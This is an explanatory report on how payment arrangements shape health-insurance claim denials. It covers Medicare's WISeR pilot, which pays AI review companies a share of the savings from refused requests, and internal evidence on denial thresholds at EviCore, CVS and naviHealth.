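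Whether insurers overpay their own clinics is disputed. *UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers* compares what UnitedHealthcare and rival insurers pay providers under employer and individual insurance. According to Healthcare Dive, in 2024 UnitedHealthcare paid Optum's practices 62% more than its rivals did, and other practices 38% more. That is a price premium for Optum of about 17% (1.62 ÷ 1.38). The premium was 61% in areas where UnitedHealthcare had at least a quarter of the market. UnitedHealth told reporters that it pays Optum in line with other providers and called the study "flat-out wrong", according to BenefitsPRO (2025). The comparison is descriptive, so it cannot establish why the prices differ, but an insurer avoiding refunds would pay a premium of this kind.

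An insurance group also saves less by refusing care at clinics it owns. If a clinic charges $1,000 for a procedure that costs it $600 to perform, the parent company saves $600 by refusing the procedure at its own clinic and $1,000 by refusing it at an independent one. In *Fragmented Insurance and Billing Frictions*, League, Shepard and Wagner (2026) studied claims in Massachusetts and found that insurers denied fewer claims from providers in their own group, which fits this incentive. They suggest that the two sides may have less reason to fight over money, but also that providers know their own insurer's billing rules better.

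### Administrators of self-funded plans

When an employer pays the claims, an administrator on a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra by refusing one. It also has to pay for handling any appeal and may hear complaints from the employer's staff. These are reasons to approve claims, but employers also compare administrators on what their health plans cost, so an administrator that approves everything may lose the customer.

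A performance guarantee builds that pressure into the fee. Suppose an administrator promises to keep medical spending under a target and forfeits ten cents of its fee for each dollar above it. When spending is over the target, s is 0.1 and a wrongful denial gains the administrator $82, but s falls to zero when spending is safely under. An employer could instead audit a sample of denials and cut the fee for each wrong one, which would raise D.

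Some administrators take a share of savings. *Tiara Yachts, Inc. v. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Mich* (2025), a ruling by the federal Sixth Circuit appeals court, describes one such fee. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan administered the health plan of Tiara Yachts, a boat builder, for a monthly fee. In 2018 it enrolled its self-funded customers in a programme that hired outside firms to recover overpayments to providers and prevent new ones, and it kept 30% of the savings. The programme targeted overpayments, not medical necessity. But if an administrator earned 30% on any claim it refused, it would gain $266 by wrongly refusing a $1,000 claim.

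Tiara Yachts complained about the opposite error, overpayment. It alleged that the administrator's system paid some out-of-state providers whatever they charged, that the administrator knew this, and that it then collected fees for correcting its own mistakes. A $1,000 overpayment comes out of the employer's money, not the administrator's, and the administrator earns $300 for recovering it. A savings fee can therefore reward wrongful approvals as well as wrongful denials, if the administrator later recovers the money.

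The court did not decide whether the allegations were true, because at that stage it had to assume they were. It let the lawsuit proceed because the administrator controlled the plan's money, which made it a fiduciary, meaning it had a legal duty to act in the interest of the plan and its members. Another appeals court had earlier rejected a similar case in Massachusetts, where the plan itself gave final approval to claims.

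Insurers that sell policies and also administer employers' plans pay some claims with their own money and others with employers' money, so their handling of the two can be compared. Georgetown CHIR's *Questionable Conduct* describes how UnitedHealth recovered overpayments. When the company decided it had overpaid a doctor for one patient, it deducted the sum from its next payment to that doctor for a patient in a different plan. In 2017, a federal court found that every overpayment among the claims it reviewed had come from plans that UnitedHealth insured with its own money. Most of the recoveries came out of payments by self-funded plans. UnitedHealth insured only 22% of its plans itself, so an even-handed search should have found mostly overpayments by employers. The court reviewed a limited set of claims, but the pattern suggests that the company looked harder for mistakes that had cost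 it money.

Weaker evidence suggests that administrators also bargain less hard when spending employers' money. Becker's *Self-funded plans have little leverage to negotiate with providers* reports that in 2021 self-funded plans paid 8% more for endoscopies and 7% more for colonoscopies than plans whose insurer bore the cost. But Word & Brown's *Self-Insured Employers Pay More For Medical Procedures Than Fully Insured Employers* notes that the researchers found much smaller differences when they compared plans of the same type.

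### Medicare's claims contractors

Traditional Medicare reimburses its regional contractors for the cost of processing and reviewing claims. Medicare keeps any money they refuse to pay out, so s is zero, and it also pays for their work on appeals. Contractors therefore have no direct financial reason to refuse a valid claim.

Medicare contractors have little reason to catch an invalid claim. This may help explain why, as HHS OIG found, they paid $3.6 million for spinal injection sessions beyond Medicare's limits, although slow computer checks or unclear rules could have produced the same result. Pressure for stricter review has to come from Medicare's instructions and audits. The WISeR pilot changes this by paying the reviewing companies a share of the savings.

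### Why payers approve most requests

Medicare Advantage plans approve more than nine requests in ten, although the arithmetic so far implies that they should refuse nearly everything. Part of the reason is that a and r are not fixed. A 10% appeal rate is plausible for a plan that refuses selectively, but if the plan started refusing requests that plainly met its rules, doctors would appeal far more often and almost always win. *Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away*, a study of doctors' billing, found that doctors are more likely to dispute a refused claim when more money is at stake and when they have a better chance of collecting it. But even if every appeal succeeded, refusing a $1,000 service would remain profitable until patients appealed about 91% of refusals, so appeals alone are unlikely to explain the high approval rate.

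That leaves D, which must be around $900 or more for the plan to have a financial reason to approve a typical valid request of this size. Fines are too rare to add up to that, but quality ratings could contribute more. Medicare rates Medicare Advantage plans from one to five stars and pays bonuses to the better ones. Suppose a plan with 100,000 members earns a bonus of $500 per member, or $50 million a year. If 1,000 extra wrongful denials raised its chance of losing the bonus by one percentage point, they would cost it $500,000 on average, or $500 each. If the chance rose by three points, they would cost $1,500 each, and denying would no longer save the plan money. It is hard to know how much denials actually affect a rating, because a plan's stars depend on many measures unrelated to coverage decisions.

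When members leave, a plan loses their premiums, but the effect on D depends on who leaves. A plan loses money when a healthy member leaves and may save money when a very sick one does, which would give insurers a reason to deny the sickest patients most often. League and colleagues looked for this pattern among people with individual policies, where they expected the incentive to be strongest, and did not find it. High spenders had more claims denied because they had more claims, but insurers denied the same share of their claims as of other members' claims.

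Professional duty may also limit refusals, but it works differently from these costs. A nurse or doctor who reviews requests usually keeps none of the $910, and may apply the criteria honestly without considering what the employer gains. League and colleagues' model of an insurer's decisions allows for something similar, because the insurer loses some value whenever a patient gets the wrong treatment, apart from any money it pays. A duty of this kind could be enough to explain most approvals. If so, replacing the reviewer with software would remove part of what has limited refusals, unless the insurer builds the same restraint into the software.

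Each of these restraints is stronger for some requests than for others. A plan that refuses a scan after a clear cancer diagnosis risks an angry doctor, a lost appeal and a newspaper article. A plan that refuses an injection because the patient had five weeks of physiotherapy and its policy requires six risks very little, since nobody can easily show that the refusal was wrong. D is larger when the patient's right to the treatment is clearer, so the payment contract should matter most in doubtful cases. It should also matter when the payer writes its criteria, because a stricter rule makes some valid requests invalid, and denying them then no longer counts as wrongful.

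### How denials respond to money

League and colleagues found that insurers denied charges for the cheapest twentieth of services about five times as often as for the most expensive twentieth. Many common denials were for blood draws and basic laboratory tests. If insurers denied claims mainly to save money, one might expect them to concentrate on expensive care.

To explain this, the economists first modelled a single doctor and a single insurer. The doctor is tempted to bill for more treatment than the patient needs, and the insurer audits just enough claims to remove the temptation. If the bigger treatment costs $1,000 and brings the doctor $200 more profit, the insurer needs to audit 20% of those claims. If each audit costs $50, it denies only 1% of them. In this model, the doctor would also never bill for a service the insurer does not cover. In Massachusetts, however, insurers denied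 14% of charges, and 28% of the denials were for procedures that the insurer refused more than 80% of the time.

The model fits much better when it includes several insurers with different rules and a doctor who cannot tailor each bill to the insurer. The data support this explanation. When patients changed insurers, their denial rate rose by about five percentage points, often because the doctor had billed the old insurer. Many denials therefore result from confusion and would happen even if s were zero. The pattern does not rule out a motive to save, because doctors take more trouble over expensive bills and are less likely to dispute refusals of small ones. It also concerns claims for care already given, whereas prior authorization tends to cover expensive treatments.

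Comparisons between types of payer give mixed evidence. In the Massachusetts data, Medicare Advantage had the highest denial rate and the state's Medicaid programme the lowest, as the formula would suggest. But *Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away* found that Medicaid refused doctors' claims several times as often as Medicare or commercial insurers did. The programmes also differ in their patients, prices and rules, so neither comparison isolates the effect of who keeps the savings.

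It is more informative to look at the same payer when its stakes change. *Corporate Moral Hazard in U.S. Health Insurance*, a University of Maryland dissertation, uses the fact that most Americans leave commercial insurance for Medicare at 65. An insurer that expects to lose a member soon will not pay for illness that appears after the member leaves, so D shrinks. In New Hampshire's claims from 2018 to 2023, after adjusting for patient and clinician differences, denial rates rose by 2.1 percentage points at age 60 and fell by about 8.6 points after the move to Medicare. Insurance company leaders also acknowledged in interviews that the average length of membership affected how they handled expensive claims.

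The interviews are more persuasive than the numbers. The fall at 65 may only mean that Medicare reviews less, and the rise came five years before the switch, when people's health and treatments are changing anyway.

A recent change to Medicare's drug benefit increased what a plan gains from a wrongful refusal. Once patients reach a yearly limit on what they pay for drugs, their plan shares the remaining cost with Medicare and the manufacturer. In 2025 the plan's share rose from 15% to 60%, according to the Lupus Foundation of America. Assuming appeals did not change, a plan's gain from wrongly refusing $10,000 of drug costs above the limit rose from $1,370 to $5,510.

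*Changes in Medicare Part D coverage in competitive classes* (Zheng, Campbell and Patterson, 2026) tracked 59 brand-name drugs with close competitors from 2024 to 2026. The average share of members whose plan covered a given drug fell from 47.4% to 35.6% in plans that sell only drug coverage, and from 52.3% to 46.4% in Medicare Advantage plans. In commercial insurance, which the change did not affect, it fell only from 71.4% to 70.3%. The formula may also explain why the fall was twice as large in drug-only plans. If a patient goes without a drug and gets worse, a Medicare Advantage plan pays for the hospital stay, whereas a drug-only plan does not. But drug-only plans were also struggling for other reasons. Their number fell from 464 to 360 in a single year, which Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) links to pressure on premiums and to having fewer ways than Medicare Advantage plans to offset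 higher costs.

The researchers work for the National Pharmaceutical Council, which drug companies fund, and they acknowledge that their design cannot separate the new rule's effect from earlier trends. Plans had been dropping more drugs for years, partly to win larger discounts from the makers of those they kept. Coverage also rose in a few classes, including migraine drugs in both kinds of Medicare plan. And a plan that drops a drug usually still covers a competitor, so many patients will have switched. Even so, Medicare plans cut coverage when their share of the bill quadrupled, while commercial plans did not. The Medicare plans made these cuts by changing the list of covered drugs, which adds no wrongful denials.

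## Paying reviewers a share of the savings: Medicare's WISeR pilot

On January 1, 2026, CMS began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which runs through 2031 and applies to traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, a private technology company reviews requests for a list of procedures, and CMS pays it part of what Medicare would have spent on the ones it refuses. Medicare's regional contractors, by contrast, gain nothing by refusing a claim.

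CMS gave its reasons for the pilot in *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). Paying doctors for each service gives them a reason to bill for more, and one estimate puts traditional Medicare's spending on low-value care in 2022 at between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion. Members of Medicare Advantage plans, which routinely use prior authorization, receive 9.2% fewer low-value services than people in traditional Medicare. Traditional Medicare already required prior authorization for a few items. Its spending on five outpatient procedures with such a rule, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, was $51 million in the last six months of 2019 and $35 million in the same months of 2023. Evaluators of a similar rule for routine ambulance trips found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

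This is reasonable evidence for prior authorization, although the outpatient figures span a pandemic and have no control group. It doesn't support paying reviewers by results, because Medicare's regional contractors handled those earlier requests and received no share of the savings.

### The services, the companies and the doctor's choice

Doctors in the six states now need approval for steroid injections near the spinal nerves, fusion of the neck vertebrae, repair of spinal fractures, some knee surgery for arthritis, several implanted nerve stimulators, incontinence devices and treatments for impotence. In some regions the list also includes skin substitutes, which are synthetic products for wounds that do not heal. CMS tried to choose elective procedures that are not the usual first treatment, so that a delay would not endanger the patient. It also wanted each procedure to cost more than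 its review.

According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's WISeR Model* (2026), about 207,500 of the 6.4 million people with traditional Medicare in these states had one of the listed services in 2024. Nationwide, 86% of those who had one were treated for orthopedic pain. But skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that Medicare spent on the listed services nationwide, because their average price per treatment had risen from $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. On the day the pilot began, CMS cut the price of skin substitutes across the country from an average of $1,470 per square centimetre to $127.28 for most uses. KFF expected this cut to save far more than the pilot.

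Hanson's Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* names four of the companies. Genzeon reviews requests in New Jersey, Zyter in Arizona, Virtix Health in Washington and Innovaccer in Ohio. InsuranceNewsNet's *AI is coming to Medicare claims* adds Cohere Health and Humata Health, which leaves Oklahoma and Texas to those two.

According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor can ask for approval first or treat the patient and then send in the bill. If the doctor asks first, the company should answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient, and an approval lasts 120 days. If the doctor bills without asking, the regional contractor holds the claim and passes it to the company, which requests the patient's records. The doctor has 45 days to send them, and the company then has three days to decide.

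CMS describes prior authorization under the pilot as optional, but the only choice is when the company reviews the case. Medicare previously had staff review fewer than 1% of claims.

Software can approve a request by itself. Before the company refuses one, a licensed clinician must review it and confirm that it fails Medicare's coverage rules, which are the same ones Medicare's regional contractors apply. The value of this check depends on how closely the clinician looks. The company may also refuse a request for inadequate paperwork, and CMS can pay the company for that refusal as long as the request includes a few basic details, such as the patient's number and the place of treatment.

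### What a refusal pays

CMS calculates the payment for each refused request as

B × (1 − d) × 25% × q

B is the average amount Medicare paid in that state over the previous 12 months for a visit that included the procedure. It covers other services on the same bill and date but not the patient's share of the cost. CMS uses an average because a refused request never produces a bill. When the company refuses a claim after treatment, CMS uses the amount on the claim instead.

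The discount, d, is the share of claims for that procedure that the state's regional contractor denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. Medicare would have saved that money anyway, so CMS does not credit the company with it. The quality multiplier, q, depends on the company's score for accuracy, speed and other measures. It is 100% for a company that earns at least 85% of the available points, 95% for a score between 60% and 84%, and 90% for anything lower.

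Suppose Medicare spends $1,000 on a procedure and the contractor used to deny 10% of claims for it. The company receives $1,000 × 0.9 × 0.25 = $225 for each refusal that qualifies for payment, or $202.50 if it has the lowest quality score. A company with that score can make up the loss with about 11% more of these refusals, or 1,111 instead of 1,000.

The amounts vary greatly between procedures. The next table applies the same 10% discount to KFF's national averages for 2024 and to the roughly $174 a session that Medicare paid doctors for spinal steroid injections in 2019 and 2020.

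| Procedure | Medicare spending per visit | Payment per refusal, top quality score | Payment per refusal, lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | $1,000 | $225 | $202.50 |
| Spinal steroid injection, doctor's fee only | $174 | $39 | $35 |
| Implanted stimulator | $17,200 | $3,870 | $3,483 |
| Skin substitute at the 2024 price | $21,200 | $4,770 | $4,293 |
| Skin substitute after the price cut | about $2,000 | $450 | $405 |

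The company pays for every review itself and earns nothing from approvals. If it handles only injections and earns $39 per refusal, it must refuse about 13% of requests to cover its costs when a review costs $5, and 26% when a review costs $10. These rates should be lower where a hospital's charges raise the average bill. For stimulators, a company that spends $50 on each review breaks even by refusing about one request in 75. A company that found nearly all injection requests valid would lose money on them, however accurate its software was.

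Paying by results has advantages for taxpayers. Medicare pays nothing for reviews that find no waste, and a slow or expensive reviewer bears its own costs. Medicare has long paid some auditors a share of what they recover, but those auditors examine claims Medicare has already paid, so their mistakes cannot keep a patient from getting treatment.

CMS's current guide sets the companies' share at 25% of the savings, but some articles, including the blog post *Should Medicare's AI Gatekeeper Have the Power to Deny Your Care?* (2026), put it at 10% to 20%. The lower range may come from the original payment terms, because CMS revised the guide on December 23, 2025, nine days before the launch, to reflect an amendment to those terms. The 2025 request for applications gave no percentage, however, and CMS's list of revisions does not include the old rate. The discount is unlikely to explain the difference.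 A company with a full quality score would end up with 20% only if the contractor had denied a fifth of claims in 2025, and CMS's example of a discount was 3%.

### What discourages wrongful refusals

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the checks meant to stop companies from refusing valid requests. A doctor can correct a refused request and resubmit it as often as necessary, and can ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty. If the doctor resubmits within 120 days and the company approves, the company loses its payment. It can earn only one payment for the whole series, and it reviews resubmissions at its own expense. CMS argues that this gives the companies a reason to get the first decision right.

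The argument also holds for refusals that doctors contest. Suppose a company wrongly refuses the $1,000 procedure and a second review would cost it $20. If the doctor gives up, the company makes $225. If the doctor resubmits and wins, it loses $20. On average, the company makes money unless about 92% or more of the doctors resubmit and win. If half do, it makes $102.50 per wrongful refusal. The company also decides the resubmissions, so it gives up its fee whenever it reverses a wrongful refusal.

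Independent review comes later and is harder to get. A doctor cannot appeal a refused request directly, but has to perform the procedure anyway, bill Medicare and receive a denial, which can then be appealed in the usual way. Few doctors are likely to risk going unpaid for a $17,200 stimulator, and refusing such expensive procedures also earns the company the most. If an appeal succeeds, CMS takes back the company's payment, even one from an earlier quarter. Appealing is easier for a doctor who treated the patient without asking first, because the company's refusal is then itself a denied claim.

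CMS's definitions also leave some smaller gaps. If a doctor tries again after 120 days, CMS treats the request as new, so the company apparently keeps its payment for the first refusal even if it approves the second request. It also seems to keep the payment if the patient finds another doctor, because only a request from the same doctor counts as a resubmission. In 2025 CMS planned to hold payments for up to a year when a doctor resubmitted. It now starts settling each quarter's accounts 120 days after the quarter ends, and it can advance half of the expected payment.

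Audits could be the strongest safeguard because they can catch wrongful refusals that no doctor contests. CMS says it will regularly check whether the companies' decisions follow Medicare's rules. The results count towards the quality score, which can reduce a company's pay by at most 10%, but CMS can also demand a plan of correction, withhold payment altogether or end the contract. Losing a contract that could last until 2031 would cost a company much more than it gains from a few wrongful refusals, so the audits could work well if CMS reads enough files and is willing to remove a company.

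CMS also requires the companies to exempt reliable doctors. A doctor qualifies by submitting at least ten requests in an assessment period of up to a year and having 90% of them approved. Companies can set a lower standard but not a higher one. The exemption lasts at least a year, during which the company can ask for records on no more than ten claims. The company earns nothing from refusing an exempt doctor's requests. This spares doctors who follow the rules most of the paperwork, but the companies' own decisions determine who reaches 90%, so a company that refuses too readily will also exempt fewer doctors.

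Unlike capitation, these checks don't make a company pay for what happens to the patient later. If a refusal leads to a hospital stay, Medicare pays the bill and the company keeps its fee. CMS does plan to watch for signs of harm, such as more surgery or pain medication prescriptions among patients whose injections the companies refused.

### The first months

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for records of the pilot in March 2026 and published about 1,000 pages of them in September. Lena Cohen describes the records for EFF in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (2026). CMS had launched the pilot six months after announcing it, despite warnings that this was too soon.

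About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. It blamed changing requirements and too little time to test the system with doctors. Innovaccer said that because CMS would not postpone the start, it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Automatic approval earned Innovaccer nothing under the payment formula. It was also the safer error for patients, since no one went without treatment because unfinished software had refused it.

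Yet by March, doctors in Ohio were complaining of long waits. One had seen three patients cry at the bedside because they had heard nothing about a procedure for spinal fractures. Another had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number that links an approval to the bill. According to EFF, status reports from the early months show that companies missed the three-day limit on a significant number of requests and left one unanswered for 83 days.

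Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Medicare Advantage plans approve more than nine requests in ten, though for a much wider range of services. Virtix may have refused so many because doctors in Washington were ordering a lot of care that Medicare doesn't cover, because they had not learned what paperwork to send, or because Virtix was too strict. Its financial incentive makes the last explanation worth investigating, but the number of refusals alone is not enough to confirm it. Some of the refused patients will have been approved on a later attempt.

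CMS had noticed some of these problems itself. Hanson reports that CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March. On February 6, it told Genzeon that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Three weeks later it wrote to Zyter, which had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients. In March it told Virtix that doctors had received blank or incomplete letters and that its pattern of denials raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance.

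Innovaccer missed two deadlines for opening its online portal, on January 5 and February 5. CMS demanded a plan of correction and threatened to withhold the company's payments.

Genzeon replied that it took "full responsibility" and had resolved most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter said it had joined the pilot about a month after the others and that its problems were technical and did not affect clinical reviews. It said it had been meeting the deadlines since February 28. The released files contain no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer.

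The letters are evidence that CMS was supervising the companies and acted within weeks. They mostly concern lateness and missing paperwork, and Hanson notes that they do not establish whether patients lost necessary care. Doctors and patients interviewed for *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) called the trial "horrendous", and hospitals in Washington State reported waits of several weeks. These critics have reason to dislike the pilot, but CMS's own records support their complaints about delay.

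Delays would matter more if CMS extended the pilot to urgent care. A June 2025 planning document in EFF's files lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans among the ideas for later years. CMS has not decided to add any of these. Adding them would depart from its original rule of choosing procedures for which a delay is unlikely to be dangerous.

### The fall in procedures

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first measurement of the pilot's effects in the medical journal JAMA on October 26, 2026. University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* describes how the researchers used Epic Cosmos, a database of more than 300 million patients' electronic health records, to count how often people with traditional Medicare received the listed procedures each month. They compared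 the six pilot states with the other states and the District of Columbia, over the two years before the pilot and its first six months.

Neprash and Barnett compared the change in use of services in the pilot states with the change elsewhere, because a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the pilot's effect with national trends, such as the price cut for skin substitutes. They also checked services that CMS had planned to include but never did. These are presumably the two that KFF says CMS postponed, deep brain stimulation and an operation for a narrowed spinal canal. If something other than prior authorization had reduced procedures in the pilot states, use of these services should have fallen too.

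The table shows their estimates beside the raw changes from *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026), a newsletter article by a doctor who writes for employers.

| Services | Raw change in pilot states | Raw change elsewhere | Estimated effect, January to June | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal steroid injections | −7% | +14% | −15% | about −21% | about −9% |
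| Other listed services | −22% | −4% | about −20% | −21% | −18% |
| Planned but never included | −2% | +5% | not significant | | |

The pilot very probably caused a fall, but the size of that fall is less certain than the estimates suggest, especially for injections. Two-thirds of the 21-point raw gap comes from growth in the other states, and the estimate assumes that injections would have grown about as fast in the pilot states without the pilot. If they would have grown only 5%, the raw figures imply a fall of 11% rather than 18%.

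The comparison with the services that CMS left out is reassuring but not conclusive. Their use fell by nearly 7% in the pilot states relative to the others (0.98 ÷ 1.05 = 0.93). The difference was not statistically significant, but a modest trend would be hard to detect because these procedures are uncommon. Such a trend could account for little of a 20% fall but for much more of the 9% fall in injections in the second quarter.

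Levin-Scherz also thinks the data cover all patients, not just those with Medicare, which would mean the effect on Medicare patients was larger. The University of Minnesota, where Neprash works, describes the patients in the data as traditional Medicare patients.

Neprash and Barnett suggest that the effect on injections faded because the companies fixed early problems, because doctors learned what the reviewers wanted, or both. Slow approvals may also have delayed some injections from the first quarter until the spring. If so, part of the first quarter's fall was not a saving. The exemption for reliable doctors cannot explain the change because it did not start until July.

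Barnett, who is also a physician, wonders whether the extra work is worth what may be "relatively little change in who gets care". That concern applies more to the injections than to the other services, where most of the decline lasted.

Medicare spent about $2 billion nationwide in 2024 on the listed services other than skin substitutes. If the pilot states accounted for about 20% of that, the same as their share of patients, Medicare spent roughly $400 million there. A lasting drop of 15% to 20% would save $60 million to $80 million a year. The companies would receive at most a quarter of this, and probably much less, because they earn nothing when a doctor decides not to request approval.

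In Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), Neprash says the key question, which she and Barnett cannot yet answer, is whether the averted care was wasteful. Health records show that a patient did not have an injection, but not whether a company refused it, the doctor never requested it, or the patient gave up waiting. They also don't show whether the request would have met Medicare's rules, or whether the patient's pain got worse. To answer the question, independent doctors would have to read a sample of the refused requests, as the inspector general's reviewers did for Medicare Advantage, and researchers would have to follow the patients.

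The study also cannot isolate the effect of paying by results, because prior authorization, AI tools and the 25% share all began in the same states on the same day. Drug use fell by a similar amount, about 27%, when private plans required authorization, which suggests that the requirement alone could produce a drop of this size. CMS could have tested the payment method by letting regional contractors, who are paid for their costs, review the same procedures in some of the states.

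### The dispute in Congress

Four Democratic senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. GAO's decision, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (May 12, 2026), concludes that it should have. The health department had argued that its announcement was only guidance, that the companies had volunteered, and that the coverage rules had not changed.

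GAO replied that doctors in the six states had little choice about taking part. Regional contractors must follow the companies' decisions on the listed procedures, so CMS had in effect given the companies authority over those claims. The companies' use of new technology, or the money they would earn from claims Medicare did not pay, could change which claims succeed. GAO was judging what the pilot might do, and said its actual effect on coverage decisions was unclear. It also noted that CMS had taken steps to prevent mistakes.

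The decision let opponents use a special procedure for cancelling federal rules. A week later, Representatives Landsman and DelBene introduced *H.J. Res. 187* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a resolution to end the pilot. A similar attempt by Senator Ron Wyden failed in July, when the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking it up. The vote followed party lines, according to *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026).

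Opposition to the pilot comes from both parties. The Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee voted in September 2025 to bar spending on it, but Congress left the ban out of the funding law it passed in February 2026. The committee approved another ban in June 2026, but the bill containing it stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that keeps the pilot running until December 11, 2026. Opponents could try to attach a ban to the next spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027, and a House Democratic task force has already recommended abolishing the pilot.

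## How cost targets enter the software and the reviewer's job

A payment contract rewards or penalises a company as a whole. The nurse who reviews a request may never see the contract, and its payments don't change how a program runs, so a savings goal affects individual decisions only when managers build it into the work. They can do this by setting the threshold for human review, setting goals for staff, choosing what the software predicts, or choosing the past decisions used to train it.

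### EviCore's adjustable threshold

Many insurers hire outside companies to decide prior authorization requests for specialised care. The largest is EviCore, which Cigna owns. It works for more than 100 insurers and handles requests for about 100 million people. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated it in 2024, using internal documents and interviews with former employees, most of them anonymous.

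When a doctor's office submits a request, EviCore's algorithm estimates the chance of approval. If the estimate is high enough, the software approves the request at once. If not, nurses and doctors compare it with EviCore's guidelines, and only a doctor can refuse it. Five former employees said EviCore could adjust the threshold, which some insiders called "the dial", to send more requests for review.

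Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests. The algorithm scores 600 of them above 95%, 200 between 75% and 95%, and 200 below 75%. Reviewers refuse 40% of the lowest group and 15% of the middle group. If the threshold is 75%, they read the 200 requests below it and refuse 80. If the threshold is 95%, they read 400 and refuse 110. The higher threshold increases denials by 38%, even though the guidelines are the same and only reviewers refuse requests.

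Some of the 30 extra denials will be correct. If 20 of the 200 middle requests break the rules and the reviewers catch them all, the other ten are mistakes that the lower threshold would have avoided. When software can only approve requests, only a person can deny them, so the additional human review that critics of AI in insurance usually ask for produces more correct denials and more wrongful ones.

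EviCore promises insurers that for every dollar they pay it, they will spend three dollars less on medical care and other costs. If it charged $20 per request for services costing $1,000 on average, it would have to cut their spending by an average of $60 per request, which means refusing six requests in every 100 without being overturned. If doctors learned the guidelines and stopped sending invalid requests, EviCore would have no correct refusals left to make but would still have promised the same return.

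Some savings come from requests that doctors never file, as probably happened with Medicare's drug plans. In 2019 EviCore told Vermont's Medicaid programme that radiology scan requests had fallen by 16%, and cardiology scan requests by 38% in a little over a year. Cigna says doctors order fewer inappropriate services once they know the evidence, while doctors say the process also discourages valid requests. Such savings would help EviCore keep its promise without changing the threshold.

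Former employees said EviCore sent more requests to review when its savings looked too small to justify a contract, sometimes without telling the insurer. They said it sent fewer when doctors or employers complained about refusals. Some of its contracts add a direct incentive. For example, EviCore might accept a budget of $10 million a year for an insurer's MRI scans, pay the claims itself, and keep or share whatever is left.

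Cigna replied that EviCore uses algorithms only to speed up approvals, that it applies the same guidelines to every client, and that reviewers work separately from the teams that build algorithms and deal with clients. Cigna's reply and the former employees' account could both be true, because moving the threshold changes how many requests reviewers check against the guidelines without changing the guidelines. EviCore refused almost 20% of requests in Arkansas, in full or in part, compared with about 7% for Medicare Advantage plans. That gap is a poor measure of the threshold's effect, because EviCore handles expensive specialised procedures, which insurers probably refuse more often anyway.

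### What a threshold was worth to CVS

Internal documents from CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, attach a dollar figure to the choice of threshold. They appear in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, who collected more than 280,000 pages from CVS, UnitedHealthcare and Humana.

In 2019 CVS tested a model that predicted whether its staff would approve a stay in a hospital or other facility. Analysts tried two settings on nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests.

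| | "Maximize savings" | "Maximize auto-approvals" |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approvals that CVS staff thought should have been denials | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Net result for CVS | gain of about $3.6 million | loss of more than $400,000 |

The looser setting saved more staff time, but in CVS's view it also mistakenly approved roughly 3,000 more stays, at a cost of more than $8 million. As the subcommittee describes it, the test put no dollar value on the opposite mistake, in which the stricter setting sends a valid request to a reviewer who then refuses it. That refusal would appear as a saving in CVS's accounts.

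The rate of mistaken approvals was 5.2% for post-acute care and 0.5% for ordinary hospital admissions. A later presentation suggested automatically approving only 2.0% of Medicare Advantage post-acute requests, compared with 12.2% of all requests in that division. CVS did not start using the model until May 2023, and then only for nursing facilities. It told the subcommittee that it had kept trying to approve more cases automatically.

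A CVS presentation from October 2022 shows why the company was so cautious about approvals. Automating as many as 174,000 admission reviews would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 per automated approval. Denying 225,000 admissions had saved $2.5 billion, or about $11,100 per denial, roughly 145 times as much.

### Goals for staff, and nH Predict

After a hospital stay, many older patients need a few weeks in a nursing facility. The company naviHealth manages this care for Medicare Advantage plans. Its program, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in May 2020 and had it manage post-acute care for UnitedHealth's own members the following year.

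Ross and Herman, reporters at the medical news site STAT, reported that the program estimated a patient named Walter would need 16.6 days in a nursing facility. They also reported that two days before her coverage was denied, a naviHealth medical director cited that number in arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. The Senate documents include the same estimate for a patient admitted in June 2019, apparently Walter, whose lawyer said the denial came on the 17th day. UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth.

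An estimate based on similar patients describes a typical stay, and many patients will need longer. The estimate becomes a limit if managers judge staff by how closely they follow it. STAT reported in November 2023 that naviHealth had told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. For an estimate of 16.6 days, 3% is about half a day and 1% is about four hours.

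Nobody can predict one person's recovery that precisely, so such a target makes sense only as an average over many patients. Suppose a case manager has 20 patients with predicted stays of 17 days each, or 340 days in total. The 3% target allows about ten extra days and the 1% target about three. If one patient catches an infection and needs two more weeks, the manager misses either target unless other patients go home early.

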